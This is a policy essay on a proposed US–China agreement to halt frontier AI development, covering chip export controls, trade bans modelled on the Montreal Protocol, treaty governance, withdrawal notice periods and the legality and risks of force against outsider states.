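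The temptation would be stronger with AI. A South Korean bomb would have added little to the US arsenal, but American companies can rent and use data centers in allied countries. Governments already treat chips as a reward. The UAE won looser limits on AI chips after its support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline accompanying MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If the United States kept supplying chips to the Gulf during a halt, China would have a reason to supply them to Russia or Pakistan.

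The parties could reduce this temptation by counting chips in friendly countries as their own, or by requiring both governments to approve every large sale. They would also need a better record than the nuclear exporters. Four new nuclear powers in half a century is tolerable, and fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war, so by their standard the same record on AI would be a disaster.

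### Would rewards and trade bans work?

The NPT offered countries that gave up nuclear weapons help with nuclear power. Scher and colleagues would likewise let parties own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while denying both rights to non-parties. They also suggest pooling computing power so that smaller countries would not need their own programs. This is a good offer for a country with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier, because the country would give up little and get AI it could not build.

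Sharing chips could also help a member prepare to leave. The draft therefore requires a country that withdraws to hand over or disable its large clusters during a 12-month notice period. A government determined to leave might refuse, as North Korea defied the demands and sanctions that followed its exit from the NPT. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licenses. The parties would have to develop that technology first, and countries might distrust hardware that foreigners could switch off.

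A country might also want protection from the two AI powers. American promises to defend West Germany and South Korea helped persuade them to do without nuclear weapons. But Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. A government that gave up its AI program would want something firmer than assurances, such as American troops or a formal alliance, and China could object to either.

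The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for penalties. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were damaging the ozone layer, and its Article 4 restricted trade with non-parties. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties and buying certain products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A country outside the treaty lost suppliers and customers, and each new member shrank the market left to non-parties and made staying out more expensive. A non-party could avoid the penalty by showing that it obeyed the limits.

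The parties also offered rewards. They gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and in 1990 created a fund to help pay their costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Finke counts 198 states in the protocol's parent convention on ozone, nearly every country in the world.

An AI version could ban imports of models that outsiders trained above the limit, along with services based on them. Extending the ban to goods made using those models would be hard. The Montreal parties considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and concluded that it was impractical. Customs officers would have the same trouble with AI, because they couldn't tell from inspecting a car whether it had been designed with a forbidden model.

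The larger difficulty is that outsiders might expect to gain far more from superintelligence than they did from CFCs. Companies found substitutes for CFCs at a reasonable cost, and no government expected CFCs to make it dominant. Suppose a trade ban would cost an outsider half a year's national income in total, but its leaders think controlling superintelligence would be worth ten years' income.

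| Outsider's estimated chance of success | Expected gain (years of income) | Gain after the cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The ban deters this outsider only if it thinks its chance of success is below 5%. A trade ban like Montreal's would therefore probably fail on its own against a confident government with plenty of chips. It could still work if combined with supply denial, which would lower that chance. Convincing the outsider's leaders that they could not control superintelligence might achieve more than any penalty.

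Trade bans would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The parties could bear the loss of trade with a small economy, but banning trade with South Korea would interrupt their own supply of memory chips.

### Who would write the rules?

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council could act only if the United States and China both agreed. Other parties could propose amendments, but the council could ignore their proposals. A laboratory in any country would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run in the monitored range, which covers medium-sized models.

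A surprise inspection would also need the council's unanimous approval. The United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, while France could not. Few middle powers would accept these terms willingly.

A small council could act quickly, however. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the compute limit at once for 30 days, and the two governments could then keep the change or reject it. By comparison, the NPT's parties have never amended it. Many countries helped negotiate the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, but thirty years later it still hasn't taken effect, because not all of the 44 named states that must ratify it have done so. AI could change beyond recognition during a delay that long.

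Middle powers nonetheless have a strong case for a larger role. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The case is practical as well as moral. Brookings argues that middle powers acting together can preserve some choice between American and Chinese technology. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would remove much of that choice, because neither could offer outsiders what the other refused them.

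Europe has leverage over the chip supply because neither China nor the United States can easily replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. García Herrero underrates the Netherlands in fearing that Europe will end up with rules but no leverage while the United States and China manage incidents between themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development," and the Netherlands and South Korea would be sensible first choices.

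China, meanwhile, has been building its own group of countries. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Xinhua lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

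China's legislature ratified the World AI Cooperation Agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. President Xi has presented it as an answer to the call of developing countries, and China wants it to focus on building their AI capacity. This purpose conflicts with supply denial, because China could hardly promise to help Iran or Russia develop AI while agreeing with Washington to keep chips from them.

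China could resolve the conflict by bringing WAICO's members into the bargain as parties, with supervised access to chips as the reward. They might trust an invitation from Beijing more than one from Washington. But WAICO would help much less with France, Britain or Canada, whose governments would look to Washington. García Herrero expects separate clubs to form around the two powers. If they did, each power could try to recruit the members of its own club, and countries in neither club would be the hardest to recruit.

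Finke assumes a membership between these extremes, with China and all the NATO countries inside. That would cover Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands, but leave out South Korea, Japan, India, Israel and the Gulf states. The parties could follow the example of the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its core and presented identical drafts in 1967, and other countries then won changes, including a promise of disarmament talks. If the United States and China drafted an AI agreement and left room for such changes, the process would probably be faster than an open negotiation and more acceptable to other countries than being handed a finished text.

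### Raising the limit when an outsider catches up

The 1938 battleship protocol raised a naval limit without ending the treaty. Finke envisions the parties to an AI agreement similarly raising its limit on training compute in steps. A high enough limit would have the same effect as ending the agreement. Finke would normally raise the limit when AI had become safer to develop, but would use a withdrawal clause to deal with a dangerous outsider.

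Because AI develops quickly, the length of the notice period for leaving the treaty matters a great deal. Finke imagines a non-party that was far behind but has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The notice period should be short enough for the parties to leave the treaty and stay ahead. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice, which is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

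Suppose a training run takes three months, a party already has the chips and buildings it needs, and it gives notice on the day the outsider starts construction.

| Notice period | Outsider builds in 4 months | Outsider builds in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Both finish together | Party finishes 8 months earlier |
| 12 months | Party finishes 8 months later | Both finish together |

With four months' notice, the party could fall behind only if it noticed the construction late or the outsider built faster than anyone has so far. Each month's delay in noticing would set it back a month. Finke concedes that construction may speed up, and that good monitoring of chips could give the parties earlier warning. With earlier warning, they could safely accept a longer notice period, which would leave more time to talk the outsider out of its plans.

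The 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite purpose. They want leaving to be slow and unrewarding, and a party that gave up its chips as it left would have none to use in an AI race.

The right choice between these depends on the bargain's purpose. If the two governments mainly want to stop an expensive race without being overtaken, raising the limit makes sense. They would give up some restraint, as the naval powers did in 1938, but neither would gain an advantage over the other, and both would stay ahead of the outsider.

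If the United States and China set the limit to prevent systems that nobody can control, raising it defeats the purpose. Suppose each developer that passes the limit has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 10% if one outsider passes the limit and about 27% if the United States and China do too.

Even if the parties were more careful than the outsider, and each had only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 14%, which is still worse than leaving the outsider alone. Raising the limit would reduce the danger only if the parties' stronger AI also protected people from the outsider's. If it halved the outsider's risk, the total would fall to about 9%. It is uncertain whether advanced AI could provide such a defense, and Scher and colleagues doubt it.

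Finke's recommendation doesn't fit neatly with either of the two purposes. Finke believes advanced AI endangers all of humanity, but the notice period is designed to let the signatories rejoin a race. The best defense of the recommendation is political, since governments may refuse to sign an agreement that could bind them while an outsider overtakes them.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was fairly successful. But a party could end that treaty with two years' notice, effective no earlier than the end of 1936. It is therefore a better precedent for a fixed term without early exit than for a treaty with no exit at all. Finke also proposes a fixed term of five years for AI, with a possible two-year extension.

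### Using force against an outsider

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, parties could take "Protective Actions" against any country, whether or not it had joined, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Parties would normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. They would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly, stop when the threat had ended, and not use it to take territory or change a government.

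These restraints are sensible, but the legal basis is weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen, but an outsider might be years from building anything dangerous. The parties could promise not to treat each other's strikes as aggression, but that would not take away the target's rights, because the target never agreed to it.

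Scher and colleagues reply that AI could advance too fast for anyone to wait until an attack was imminent. Israel made a similar argument when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The Council could make force lawful by authorizing it. But Russia, Britain, France, the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not authorize force against any of them.

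Past uses of force also had mixed results. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, yet Israel and the United States still saw a need to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. They also cite the 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq. UN weapons inspectors left just before it and did not return for four years, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. Governments acting on secret intelligence can be badly wrong, and the purpose of a training run would be harder to judge than that of a missile.

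The draft makes such mistakes more likely by presuming that any unauthorized development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Many universities could afford enough chips to exceed the compute limit, so an academic project in a non-party could qualify as a target. Setting a much higher threshold for using force than for ordinary violations would reduce this danger.

Strikes could also cause conflict between the two parties. Under the draft, either could strike alone, and the council would review the strike afterwards. Suppose China bombed a laboratory in South Korea that the United States considered harmless. The United States has a treaty commitment to defend South Korea, and China could block any finding against itself because the council acts by consensus. Requiring both governments to approve a strike in advance would remove most of this risk. It would also make strikes much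 less likely, since each government would usually refuse to approve strikes on its friends.

### What if the outsider has nuclear weapons?

Seven states besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. France is among the strongest candidates outside the bargain to reach the AI frontier, and Britain, India and Israel have some of the means to do so. A threat to bomb data centers in any of the seven would be hard to believe, because the target could answer with a nuclear strike.

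Scher and colleagues could say that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify the risk of a strike. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing superintelligence, and people would then have a 50% chance of losing control of it. The project carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If a nuclear war would be equally bad, a strike with a 5% chance of starting one would gain nothing, even if it ended the project for good. The strike probably would not do that, because the country could rebuild its data center within a year if it could still get chips.

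Cyberattacks would be less provocative, and their sponsors might be able to deny them. But a nuclear-armed government that found foreign code in its computers might fear that someone was also trying to disable its weapons. And if the parties were willing to bomb a data center in the UAE but not one in nuclear-armed France, ambitious outsiders without nuclear weapons would have a new reason to want them.

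The parties would therefore have to rely mainly on withholding chips from a nuclear-armed outsider and persuading it to join. Both take years, so the parties would have to start long before the outsider neared the AI frontier.
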